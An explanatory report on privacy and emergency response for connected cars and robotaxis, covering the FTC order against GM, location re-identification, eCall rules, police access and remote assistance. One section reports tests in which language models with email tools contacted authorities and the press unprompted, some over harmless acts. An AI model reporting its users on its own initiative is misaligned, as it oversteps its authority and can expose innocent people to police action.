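GM got buyers' agreement through three screens, usually at the dealership. On the first, the buyer accepted the OnStar terms. Anyone who tried to decline saw a warning that GM would deactivate all services, including automatic crash response and emergency services. The second screen had one button to accept both maintenance alerts and Smart Driver, which recorded the buyer's driving. The third summarised the buyer's choices and listed the alerts but left out Smart Driver.

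The alleged harm was partly financial. Verisk and LexisNexis compiled reports on drivers, typically covering six months, and according to The Record, many people learned of the tracking only when an insurer raised their premium or cancelled their policy. The FTC also counted the exposure of people's movements as a harm in itself. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) sets out charges that GM acted unfairly by using and disclosing the data without proper consent, and deceptively by not revealing what it did with the data.

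California also investigated GM, and its findings are in some ways worse for the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that GM gave LexisNexis the locations where drivers switched off the ignition, which showed where they parked. LexisNexis did not use these locations to rate drivers. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations. When investigators asked about the difference between the two contracts, GM answered only that the contracts required it.

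GM also let Californians opt out of the sale of their data, but according to the California Attorney General, opting out had no effect on what GM sent to Verisk and LexisNexis. GM appears to have kept all its driving data since 2016. Since 2019, its internal privacy policy had required staff to keep data no longer than needed and to assess the risks of such sales, but GM could not produce an assessment from the time it decided to sell the data. Californians do not seem to have paid higher premiums as a result, because state law forbids insurers to use driving data to set prices.

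GM made about $20 million nationwide from these two buyers. It stopped the sales after the New York Times reported on them in March 2024. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in a settlement with California that still needed court approval when Bloomberg Law published *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026).

### What the order forbids

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 13 January 2026 bans GM from disclosing location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, such as Verisk and LexisNexis, for five years. Most of the order's other terms last for 20 years. GM must get a driver's express consent before it collects, uses or discloses this data. Each unrelated service needs its own consent, so GM can't again use one button to get consent for both Smart Driver and maintenance alerts. GM also can't make a service worse for people who refuse, unless the service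 technically needs the data.

The order requires GM to publish a schedule that gives the purpose and a specific deletion time for each type of data. Waymo is not subject to the order and has published nothing as specific. GM owners can turn off the collection of location data if the car has the necessary technology, and people who decline OnStar can stop nearly all remote collection. The car can still respond to a safety problem or a call from an occupant.

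Two insurance and data industry associations wanted the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers. The insurers' association added that the ban would limit competition in insurance priced by driving behaviour and burden smaller insurers. The FTC (2026) replied that drivers who want such insurance can still send their data straight to an insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. That seems a fair answer, because those drivers know they are sharing their data.

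The order still allows GM to sell location data with express consent, to an advertising analyst now and to a consumer reporting agency after five years. GM may also use the data without consent for research, safety and product improvement, as long as it does not use the data for marketing and removes identities before giving it to outsiders. The order does not cover rental cars or company fleets.

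### What location records reveal

Simple rules can be used to infer personal details from a car's location record. The place where the car is usually parked at night is probably home, and the place where it is on weekday mornings is probably work. Two cars that begin to park overnight at the same address suggest a new relationship. The FTC found that one month of a GM driver's data revealed their routine between home and work, along with other habits.

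These inferences are often wrong about individuals. A car outside a cancer clinic every Tuesday may belong to a patient, a nurse or a patient's brother. The record also identifies the car rather than the driver, so an insurer may charge a father more because his daughter brakes hard.

Driving data can sometimes reveal which member of a household is driving. In a 2016 study, *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, Miro Enev and colleagues had 15 people drive the same car around a parking lot and along a loop of about 50 miles near Seattle. Software trained on 90% of each person's data identified the driver correctly every time in the remaining 10%. With enough training data, the brake pedal alone was a strong clue. A family has fewer drivers to tell apart than the study did, though finding a stranger among millions would be much harder.

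Companies often respond to such worries by removing names from the data. A car industry group that included GM conceded in a 2020 court filing, quoted by the FTC, that this may not work. It wrote that four random points in time and space are enough to identify a person with 95% accuracy.

The figure matches the result in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues. They took 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, without names. Each entry gave the hour and the nearest antenna. The researchers picked a few entries at random from one person's record and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same ones. Two entries were enough to single out more than half of the people, and four singled out 95%.

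The industry group overstated this slightly, because the experiment showed that a record was unique, and linking it to a name takes outside information. For example, a colleague might know when you arrived at the office on two days, when you were at a conference and when you left a party. If only one record fits all four facts, the colleague can use it to see everywhere else you went.

Being part of a larger dataset may do little to keep a person anonymous. In 2021, Ali Farzanehfar, Florimond Houssiau and de Montjoye used three months of location data and a model of how uniqueness falls as a dataset grows to estimate that four points would still single out 93% of people among 60 million. This figure is an extrapolation. The minimum they could prove was only 22% with four points, but it rose to 87% with a fifth.

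Neither study used data from cars. A car's location record omits walks and train journeys, and several people may share the car, but a position every three seconds is much more detailed than an hourly record of which antenna a phone used. GM's location records would usually have been easier to trace to a person than the phone records, since each trip starts where the car was parked and many start at home. The FTC seems to have recognised this problem, because under its order, data linked to a vehicle identification number or to the address where the car is kept does not count as de-identified.

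### Do notice and an opt-out amount to consent?

The argument for relying on privacy notices and settings is that adults can read the company's explanation of its practices, and those who object can change a setting or go elsewhere. Asking about every use would also produce so many questions that people would stop reading them. Relying on notices and settings is reasonable for a minor use that most customers expect, such as checking whether the last rider left a bag.

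By the FTC's account, many GM owners did not knowingly agree to the sale of their data. The screens they saw gave them no way to learn that GM would sell it, and refusing meant losing the service that calls for help after a crash. Drivers who let GM track their cars so that an ambulance could find them had not agreed to let an advertiser use the data to count cars passing a billboard. GM offered a setting to hide the car's location on some models from 2019, but it was off by default, and few owners could have known why they needed it.

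An owner who finds and uses an opt-out still can't tell whether it works. The opt-out GM offered in California had no effect on the data sales of concern.

The FTC order sets a stricter test of consent. The company must clearly state what data it collects, for which specific purposes and who receives it, and must offer a simple way to withdraw consent. It must do this separately from any privacy policy or terms of service. Waymo's privacy policy therefore could not meet this test alone, although riders may see other notices in the app. But much of what Waymo does with cabin video would need no consent even under the GM order, because the order exempts safety and product improvement. One member of the public asked the FTC to narrow the exceptions for safety and security and to make GM log each use of them. The FTC left the order unchanged, citing the importance of vehicles operating safely.

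The exception is sensible for finding faults, but "product improvement" can cover almost anything a company wants to build. A log of each use would at least let an inspector see how broadly GM had applied the exception.

An opt-out does even less for passengers who did not book the ride. If a man shares a friend's Waymo, only she can use the opt-out in her account. A sign in the car would tell him about the camera, but by then he may have to accept it or find another way home. The GM order doesn't help passengers much either, because it provides for consent only from the "consumer", in practice the person who enrols the car.

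In Europe, Waymo mostly relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal ground for using its cameras. This ground requires a company to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected. Relying on it is more candid than treating silence as agreement, and it can cover a passenger who never saw the terms. However, Waymo does the weighing itself, and a passenger has to write to the company to learn more about it.

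Consent makes the least sense for passers-by. Waymo tells Europeans that it may capture their faces and number plates, and it provides a form for people without an account. A pedestrian who uses the form has already been filmed, and Waymo might need to know the time, the street and what she looks like to find her in its footage. She could have opted out beforehand only by staying off the street. Waymo could not reasonably ask her first, because a driverless car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them.

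That necessity justifies the car in detecting her as it passes. It may not justify Waymo in keeping an image of her face for a year to improve its maps, and the policy gives no fixed period for deleting the image.

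## When may a vehicle's data go to rescuers, police or others?

A cabin video that helps a paramedic treat a passenger could also help an insurer raise her premium or a detective charge her. The legal rule of purpose limitation and the philosophical theory of contextual integrity offer ways to judge which of them should get the video.

### Two tests for one video

Purpose limitation is the rule that a company may not freely reuse data for a purpose other than the one it stated when collecting it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a new use without fresh consent in some cases, if it is compatible with the original purpose. To judge this, the company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. The EDPB's *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026), a guide from the board of European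 privacy regulators, applies the rule to a service that finds stolen cars. The service may transmit a car's location only once the owner has reported a theft, so it may not track the car continuously in case somebody steals it.

Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. Her later version describes a flow by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or under a court order. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer. A flow that breaks an established norm is suspect, but Nissenbaum would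 accept it if it served the setting's aims and values better than the norm did.

Suppose a 17-year-old with a teen account passes out in a robotaxi, and four people want the cabin camera's video. It shows her slumped in her seat, with a vodka bottle at her feet and a friend beside her.

| Recipient | Purpose limitation | Contextual integrity | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic | Allowed, if the company films partly to help in emergencies | Expected, because people who find someone ill tell the rescuers what they saw | Her location, whether she is breathing, and the bottle |
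| Insurer | Not allowed without separate consent | Breaks a norm, because taxi drivers don't report passengers to insurers | Nothing |
| Parent | Depends on the terms of the teen account | Parents expect to hear that a child is ill, but perhaps not to watch her evening | A phone call naming the hospital |
| Detective | A new purpose, which needs a basis in law | Acceptable for a serious crime if a court has approved it | The minutes that the warrant covers |

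The tests can give different results for insurers. If a company added "sharing with insurers" to the purposes in its privacy policy, the transfer would match a stated purpose. It would still be hard to justify under contextual integrity, because few passengers expect their taxi ride to affect their insurance. The EDPB also asks for more than a stated purpose, advising that an insurer that prices policies by driving behaviour should receive only a final score, where possible, and should also offer an ordinary policy so that drivers are free to refuse.

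Contextual integrity is less helpful where norms are unsettled. Passengers may think of a robotaxi as a taxi, whose driver sees them and soon forgets, or as a bus, whose cameras record everyone. Contextual integrity does draw attention to the friend, whom the video also concerns. If the company sends the parent the whole clip, the parent learns who else was drinking. Waymo may share incidents during trips and other safety information with the parent's linked account, and that category is broad enough that it might include a video.

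### What the eCall regulation permits

European law restricts the purposes for which eCall data may be used more strictly than it does for most other vehicle data. Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's 2015 regulation allows eCall data to be used only for handling the emergency, and requires its full deletion once it is no longer needed for that. Until a call starts, the system may keep only the car's last three locations, and nobody outside the system may have access to them. Manufacturers must make sure nobody can use eCall to track the car. Countries must set penalties for breaking these rules.

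Carmakers also have to keep eCall separate from their commercial services, so that no personal data can pass between them. Owners who refuse a commercial service must still get full use of eCall. US regulators say General Motors warned buyers that they would lose automatic crash response if they refused its connected services. These rules would prevent a carmaker in Europe from doing the same.

The emergency call centre may pass eCall data to the emergency services and their partners. According to the regulation's preamble, nobody else may receive it without the explicit prior consent of the person concerned. EENA considers the privacy concerns about eCall resolved because of this protection. That may be true of eCall itself, but Article 6 does not cover the car's navigation system, cameras or phone app, which may record the same journey.

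Article 6 defines the purpose for which data may be used by referring to severe accidents that sensors detect, while a separate paragraph requires an SOS button. A literal reading would bar a call centre from using the location of a driver who pressed the button because of a heart attack. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would make the compulsory button almost useless.

### The "vital interests" basis and its limits

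A robotaxi company in Europe needs a legal ground for telling an ambulance crew about a passenger. One ground in the GDPR covers processing that is "necessary in order to protect the vital interests" of a person. According to ICO's *Vital interests*, guidance from the British privacy regulator, this ground generally covers only matters of life and death, and only if no less intrusive measure would reasonably work. AEPD's *Vital interest and data protection*, from the Spanish regulator, gives the example of an unconscious patient who cannot consent.

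For health data, this ground applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. If a passenger who understands her situation refuses help, the company can't use it to send her medical details.

The limits are hard to apply when a passenger won't wake up, since she is probably only asleep. Staff could rely on the company's legitimate interests to report the car's location. But reporting that she is unresponsive arguably discloses health data, which legitimate interests alone do not permit. A sensible regulator would accept a brief report made in good faith, although the company would be safer if its staff recorded why they feared for the passenger's life.

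Kia's *Information on data processing*, a page from an owner's manual, gives vital interests as the legal basis for eCall too, citing a 1995 directive that the GDPR has since replaced. Legal obligation is a better basis, because the law requires the car to call after a severe crash whatever the occupants want. It would also be hard to argue that every call was necessary to save a life, since more than half of Finland's automatic eCalls were needless.

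British law also makes an exception to purpose limitation. Under the ICO's *Vital interests compatibility condition*, reusing data to protect someone's life counts as compatible with the purpose for which a company collected it. A company could therefore give a paramedic video that it had recorded to find lost phones. It would have to show that it could not protect the passenger in any other way, so it could not add her trip history unless that was needed too. In the United States, the order against General Motors has a similar exception that lets the company give a car's location to emergency responders without the driver's express consent.

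### California's rule on unnecessary data

California's rule covers personal information that is "not necessary for the safe operation of the vehicle", whoever receives it. The version adopted in April 2026, in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, keeps this phrase from 2018. If the automated driving system collects such information, the manufacturer must either anonymise it or describe in writing what it collects and how it will use it. In a driverless vehicle, the passengers receive this description.

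Buyers and lessees get more protection. The manufacturer needs their written approval to collect such information unless it anonymises the data, and it can't deny anyone use of the vehicle for refusing. California Code of Regulations' *Information Privacy* (2018) required approval from the "registered owner or lessee", but the new text refers to the "end user". That term might include a relative who regularly drives the car, but the privacy section does not define it.

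For a robotaxi passenger, the rule requires the manufacturer only to give notice or anonymise the data. The manufacturer could comply by telling her that it will use cabin video for advertising, although other privacy laws might still prohibit that use. The rule also doesn't list the data needed for safe operation. Video of the road ahead clearly qualifies. Video of a passenger might qualify when the system uses it to check her seat belt, but would hardly qualify when staff use it to look for a lost umbrella. If a separate system runs the cabin camera, the manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't apply, because it covers only data that the automated driving system collects.

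The same regulations give the state access to recordings. The car must save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) may request this data, including images and video. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The DMV may then require audio and video of the whole stop. It could therefore obtain a recording of a passenger talking to the officer, even though the investigation is about the car.

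California keeps crash data for years, while the European Union requires eCall data to be deleted as soon as possible. Both rules suit their purposes, because an investigator may need data long after an ambulance crew has finished with it.

### What rescuers need

Mesimäki and colleagues asked Finnish dispatchers and rescue workers which vehicle data they found useful. The dispatchers valued the car's location most when nobody else had called, or when the caller couldn't speak or didn't know where they were. They also used the vehicle identification number to look up the car's registration and pass the details to the rescue service. One dispatcher said that whether a car runs on gas or electricity was among the most important things to know. On the way to a crash, rescue workers can use the registration number to find out where the car's battery and safety equipment are.

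The dispatchers preferred text and a spoken description to pictures. They thought images of the scene could add to their workload and make them less efficient. One said images might take a long time to interpret and still not show the whole situation. Even useful data can interfere with a call if it is delivered badly. Another dispatcher described eCall notifications that kept repeating the coordinates, which could make it hard to hear the caller.

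These opinions come from five dispatchers who do not seem to have tried live video from cars, but their doubts are a reason to question whether more data automatically means better help. The 2015 regulation also bars the 112-based system from sending anything beyond the minimum set of data, so legislators might have to amend it before eCall could carry the live pictures and medical data that German network operators have suggested. Without an amendment, companies could offer video as a separate service with the owner's explicit consent.

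Video could help with the sleeping passenger, since a clinician might see in a few seconds that her chest is moving. Some British ambulance services text callers a link for showing the scene on live video. Control room staff ask only when they want to see something, and the caller has to agree. A robotaxi company could similarly offer the dispatcher a view of the cabin on request, rather than attach video to every call.

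Collecting medical data is harder to justify. Rescuers would benefit from knowing that a passenger has diabetes or takes blood thinners, but a taxi company would have to store this information about many people who will never need an ambulance. Many phones can already hold an emergency medical record that responders can open without the passcode, so passengers can keep the information themselves.

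Delivering the location and fuel type that cars already send directly to the public emergency centre's system would probably help more people than filming the occupants, and it would raise fewer privacy problems. In Finland, 45% of the eCall events that led to a dispatch came through private service centres. In these cases, the car's data usually doesn't reach the public centre's system directly, because the connections are not yet fully in use.

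### How police get recordings

Police can ask a company for its recordings or legally compel it to hand them over. In the United States, a judge issues a search warrant if officers show probable cause and describe what they are looking for. A subpoena requires less justification and often involves no judge. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company.

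It is unclear how far *Carpenter* protects a robotaxi passenger. The argument for protection is stronger for a year of trip records, which reveal much the same things as phone location records, than for a ten-minute cabin video. The video reveals less about her life, she probably knew about the camera, and the Court said it was not calling ordinary security cameras into question.

Police have used robotaxi footage for several years. According to a San Francisco police training document that Vice published in 2022, driverless cars record continuously and investigators had already used their footage several times. In 2023 Bloomberg reported finding at least nine search warrants for such footage in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that Los Angeles police had published a Waymo's video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and leaving. In the best-known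 cases, the footage came from cameras facing the street, so the people police were looking for had never been Waymo's customers.

Waymo has told reporters that it requires a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order. Its privacy policy is looser, and says Waymo may disclose personal information to comply with a "governmental request", without the word "enforceable" that appears elsewhere in the policy. Waymo may also disclose information to protect the "rights, property, or safety" of itself, its customers or others, where the law permits. Staff could therefore give police a video without a court order and still follow the policy.

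Carmakers have not always kept stricter promises. In 2014, the industry pledged to require a warrant or court order before giving authorities a car's location. Ten years later, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey reported that eight carmakers would hand over locations in response to a subpoena.

It is reasonable to let a company share data without a warrant in an emergency, because getting one could take too long to help a kidnapped passenger. But the company then decides alone what counts as an emergency. Amazon told Senator Markey in 2022 that it had given police footage from its Ring doorbells 11 times that year without a warrant or the owner's consent, because it judged each time that someone was in imminent danger. A later review of such decisions by a court or regulator would be a useful safeguard and needn't delay urgent help.

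Police access can interfere with rescue. At the FBI's request, a court ordered a company to let agents secretly listen to a car's occupants through its emergency service. While agents listened, the occupants could not use the service properly to call for help. In 2003, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the company did not have to cooperate, because the law allowed wiretaps only with a minimum of interference with the service. The protection was limited, since an order that left the emergency functions working might have been lawful.

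In Europe, the EDPB treats data that reveals an offence, such as a car's speed combined with its location, as especially sensitive. It says companies should generally process such data only inside the vehicle, under the driver's control. A company can't give the police data that never leaves the car, although officers may still be able to seize the car. Britain is more permissive. When Waymo needs personal data there to prevent or investigate a crime, it can rely on a "recognised legitimate interest" without having to weigh this against the passenger's interests.

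### Answering a request and starting a report

Permission to answer police requests does not imply permission to look for crimes. When a company answers a warrant, someone outside it already suspects a crime and a judge has reviewed the reasons, whereas a report started by the vehicle or its staff rests on the company's own observations. To find offences nobody has reported, the company would have to examine many passengers who have done nothing wrong.

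An automatic call for help can also lead police to the driver. In 2015 a woman in Port St. Lucie, Florida, hit another vehicle and drove away, according to local news reports. Her Ford had an emergency system that called 911 through the driver's phone after a serious impact. The dispatcher told her that the car had reported a crash and asked whether she had left the scene, which she denied. Officers then went to her home, found damage to the car and paint from the other vehicle, and arrested her.

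The Ford had detected only an impact, though people often describe this as a car turning in its driver. It would have made the same call if she had been the victim. The dispatcher was the first to suggest an offence, and the officers gathered the evidence. The call was justified because the system could not detect whether she was hurt, and someone in the other vehicle might have needed an ambulance too.

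If the same call happened in Europe and the call centre gave the driver's eCall data to police so that they could prosecute her, this would seem to go beyond the emergency purpose in Article 6. Police could still act on the other driver's account or on the paint, and national law might give them other ways to get the data.

### Software that contacts the authorities

Software with more freedom might report a suspected crime as well as an impact. In May 2025, Anthropic, an AI company, described such behaviour in the system card (a published test report) for its language model Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model tools such as email and put it in invented situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong. In one, it found signs of fraud in a drug trial and wrote to US authorities and a news organisation.

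Nobody had asked the model to report anything, but the testers had told it to act boldly in line with its values. The system card therefore shows what a model may do when its instructions encourage initiative, but doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models automatically, and used it on models from several developers. Some models tried to report organisations for plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that how often models reported varied widely between model families. Models reported more often when their instructions urged them to act morally, and less often when they had a more complex task or a detailed procedure to follow.

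These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. In January 2026 Anthropic published guidance under which Claude should treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out for now. None of these tests involved a car, and there is no good evidence that a language model can contact the police from any vehicle.

The finding about sugar still applies to vehicles because it shows that a model can react to what looks like wrongdoing even when nobody is at risk. The two 15-year-olds whom Waymo reported to police in 2026 were allegedly shooting toy guns. A model analyzing the cabin video could easily mistake toy guns for real ones, and armed officers might arrive expecting a gunman.

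### May a vehicle report its occupant?

The best argument for reporting is that somebody else may be in danger. If a passenger is strangling another passenger, the company should call the police at once, as a taxi driver would. If the driver of a private car is too drunk to stay in lane, everyone nearby is at risk, and the driver's ownership of the car doesn't justify the maker's silence. A person hit and left in the road has a stronger claim to help than the driver has to secrecy.

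Supporters can also argue that taxi drivers already report crimes, and nobody calls that surveillance. The comparison works well for a violent attack but less well for a passenger with a small bag of drugs. A taxi driver notices some things, ignores others and forgets most of them, while a company with thousands of cars could apply the same rule to every passenger and keep the video. Passengers reported by mistake would also be unable to explain themselves before the police arrived.

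Reporting a dangerous driver may not be the best response, because stopping the car removes most of the danger and reporting mainly adds punishment. In 2021 the US Congress told the road safety regulator to require new cars to have technology that can detect a drunk driver and prevent or limit driving. The law doesn't require the car to tell the police.

Critics also fear that people will disable a safety system that could get them arrested. The Florida driver's Ford needed a connected phone to call 911, so anyone worried about being reported could have disconnected the phone. Americans rejected an earlier safety system that kept cars from the 1974 model year from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. So many drivers disabled the device or complained about it that Congress banned the requirement within about a year. They were reacting to inconvenience, however,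 so this is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to fear of the police.

Laws on reporting drug overdoses are a closer comparison. When someone calls 911 about an overdose, most US states protect the caller from some drug charges, because legislators worried that witnesses would otherwise let people die to avoid arrest. Research on whether these laws save lives has had mixed results, partly because many people don't know about them. Nobody seems to have measured how many drivers would switch off crash reporting if they expected it to lead to prosecution.

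Passengers who can't disable a robotaxi's cameras can still choose another way home. If robotaxis became known for reporting drunk passengers, some of those passengers would drive drunk instead. Even if every report were accurate, the reporting would do more harm than good.

A vehicle should therefore be allowed to call for medical help even if the call exposes an offence, and staff should report any serious, ongoing danger. For past or minor offences, the company should release data only if the police obtain a warrant. Legislators could bar prosecutors from using emergency call data to bring minor charges against the person the call was meant to help, as the overdose laws do. This protection needn't extend to a driver who leaves an injured person in the road.

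## How much does a human check improve the decision?

A person who checks an alert before calling for help can prevent needless calls, but can also delay or stop necessary ones. The clearest figures come from Finland, where third-party eCalls go to a private service centre first. Mesimäki and colleagues found that 87.6% of direct eCalls were needless (16,002 of 18,270), compared with 1.9% of those that came through a service centre (31 of 1,616).

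### What the Finnish figure leaves out

Part of this gap may arise because the researchers counted calls without a category as needless. When a service centre rings, an employee can explain what happened, so the call-taker has something to record. The two groups of calls also came from different cars, because only ten makes sent any calls through a service centre. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and Finnish dispatchers thought the service centres were removing false alarms.

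The 1.9% covers only the calls that service centres passed on. The Finnish records leave out real emergencies that centre staff wrongly held back. A centre would also send very few needless calls if its staff forwarded only those in which they heard someone screaming.

A rough calculation shows how many emergencies the service centres could have missed without changing the figure. If they received the same mix of calls as the public centre, with 12.4% of them real, they would have received about 12,800 calls to pass on 1,585 real ones, and held back about 11,200. If just 1% of the calls they held back were real, they missed about 110 emergencies, and the share of needless calls would still be 1.9%. To find the true number, researchers would need to match the service centres' logs with ambulance and hospital records.

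The dispatchers also reported delays, some significant, when a call came from abroad through the manufacturer. By then someone else had often reported the crash to the public centre, and the dispatcher had to work out whether the two reports concerned the same crash. These delays matter most when no passer-by reports the crash, but nobody has measured them in minutes.

Filtering probably saves the public centre less work than one would expect from the percentages. The study counts a call as needless only if no crew went out, so filtering one out saves only the time spent on the call, about 40 seconds on average. For 11,200 calls, that is about 120 hours over nearly four and a half years. Service centres may also prevent wasted trips by crews, which take far more time, but the Finnish figures don't measure this.

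### What a remote assistant can see, hear and do

A remote assistant does for a robotaxi roughly what a service centre does for a private car. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified to the US Senate on 4 February 2026. His prepared statement, *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026), covers the company's crash record and internal approvals but not its remote staff. When questioned about them, he said they "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

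Companies gave more detail in letters to Senator Markey. His office published these letters along with Interiano's reply for Aurora. The table draws on three of the letters.

| Company | What remote staff see and hear | What they can do | Staff on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Whether a car is occupied or dirty; senior staff deal with riders after a collision | Advise the driving system, coordinate with police and arrange towing | About 70 for more than 3,000 vehicles |
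| Tesla | Video and audio from the vehicle; they can talk with riders who ask for help | Unlock doors, change the destination, restart systems and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Zoox | What the driving system sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Not stated |

The companies select and train these people mainly to give driving advice. Waymo tests them for colour blindness and spatial recognition, teaches them local road rules and retrains them every six months. Tesla prefers candidates who have done ride-hailing or similar work. The three letters include nothing about first-aid training or about whether staff can tell if a rider is breathing.

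Waymo has about 43 vehicles for each remote assistant, based on its own figures. This is only a rough guide to workload, because some vehicles are parked at any moment and assistants take requests from a shared pool. The number of assistants also excludes Rider Support, the team most likely to deal with a sleeping passenger. Waymo keeps its actual staffing ratio confidential. All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, so outsiders can't calculate how busy an assistant is.

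The senator's office pays close attention to signal travel time, which for Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. The extra 100 milliseconds could matter for advice about traffic, but it makes no practical difference to an unconscious passenger, who may wait much longer for an assistant to become free.

Some problems also need a person at the scene. In March 2026 a Waymo attempting a U-turn blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, switched off the automated driving with their help and drove the car into a garage. The episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance took another route.

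### When the assistant can't tell whether a passenger is breathing

A dispatcher who takes a call about an unconscious person needs to know whether that person is breathing. Someone in the next seat can watch the chest, feel for breath or shake a shoulder. A remote assistant may have only a camera image of a passenger wearing a thick coat in a dark cabin.

If the assistant answers "I can't tell", the dispatcher knows even less than the assistant, who can at least see the passenger. The dispatcher can't safely assume that the passenger is asleep, which is why Austin treats such calls as potential heart attacks. The assistant has established that the passenger doesn't respond, but the dispatcher still has to decide how to respond without knowing how urgent the case is.

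In the earlier worked example, 224 of 1,000 passengers were still silent after a two-minute check, and three of them were in cardiac arrest. If nobody can judge their breathing, all 224 may get the response for cardiac arrest. If a better view let assistants confirm normal breathing in 90% of the other 221, only about 25 would get it.

Dispatchers would need to be able to trust the assistant's answer about whether a passenger is breathing. A person whose heart has just stopped may gasp for several minutes, and callers often mistake this for breathing. An untrained assistant who reported these gasps as breathing would do more harm than one who said they were unsure.

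### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars, since one car can stop several times, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, also describes Waymo's data as a count of stoppages.

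Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, told supervisors that her staff had spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. SFCTA counts at least three cars that hindered emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. These are probably minimum figures, because San Francisco told the state regulator that its records can't give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected emergency response.

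The dispatchers were calling about blocked streets, but if one had needed to ask about an unconscious rider that evening, the call would presumably have joined the same queue.

### Why enough staff on an ordinary day can be too few

On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a large fleet needs few assistants for its size. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need help once every ten hours, for three minutes at a time. They make 100 requests an hour, which keeps five assistants busy on average. Ten assistants could almost always answer at once, because more than ten cars would need help at the same moment only about 1% of the time.

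A blackout affects hundreds of cars at once. If 600 of the 1,000 cars request help within a few minutes, that creates 1,800 minutes of work, which takes ten assistants three hours. With 20 assistants, the last car would still wait about an hour and a half, and on ordinary days 15 of the 20 would have nothing to do. The real queue could be worse, because stopped cars block other cars, and riders, police and dispatchers also start calling.

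Waymo can move work between its four centres if one fails, for example because of a fire alarm in Arizona, but this doesn't help when there are more requests than all four can handle. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and will bring in more people or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These measures work best before the trouble starts, since a car already stuck at a dark junction still needs help.

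Another remedy is to make cars need less help. Waymo has updated its software to handle dark traffic lights better, which should shorten the queue of cars waiting for help in the next blackout. The update may do little in an earthquake, or if the mobile network fails and assistants can't reach the cars. A company could also reserve some staff for medical alerts, so that a collapsed passenger doesn't wait behind hundreds of stopped cars. Those staff would have to stay on medical alerts even when everyone else was overwhelmed.

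### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, companies in California have had to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their driverless vehicles are on public roads. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Responders near a vehicle must be able to reach such staff just as quickly through a two-way voice link. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

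A properly staffed line should have prevented the 53-minute hold. Waymo received only 31 calls from dispatchers during the outage, so a few people with no other duties could probably have answered them. But the 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and a car that won't move may still need somebody to drive it away. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet, area or hours if it breaks the rules. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit, as it did with Cruise after a serious collision in 2023.

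The rules also require remote staff to be trained and certified for their assigned tasks. They must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. They need a valid driver's licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. Limits on working hours apply only to people who remotely drive heavy vehicles. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically do seven and a half hours of active work.

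All of this concerns responders who need to reach the company. For passengers, the California State Assembly paper lists a 2018 rule that requires the vehicle to have a two-way communication link between them and a remote operator but sets no time limit for an answer. The Public Utilities Commission requires a plan for giving passengers a timely answer but doesn't define "timely". A passenger with chest pain therefore has no right to the 30-second answer that a firefighter outside the car is entitled to. She can call 911 herself if she is able to. None of these rules appears to require a company to check on a passenger who has gone silent.

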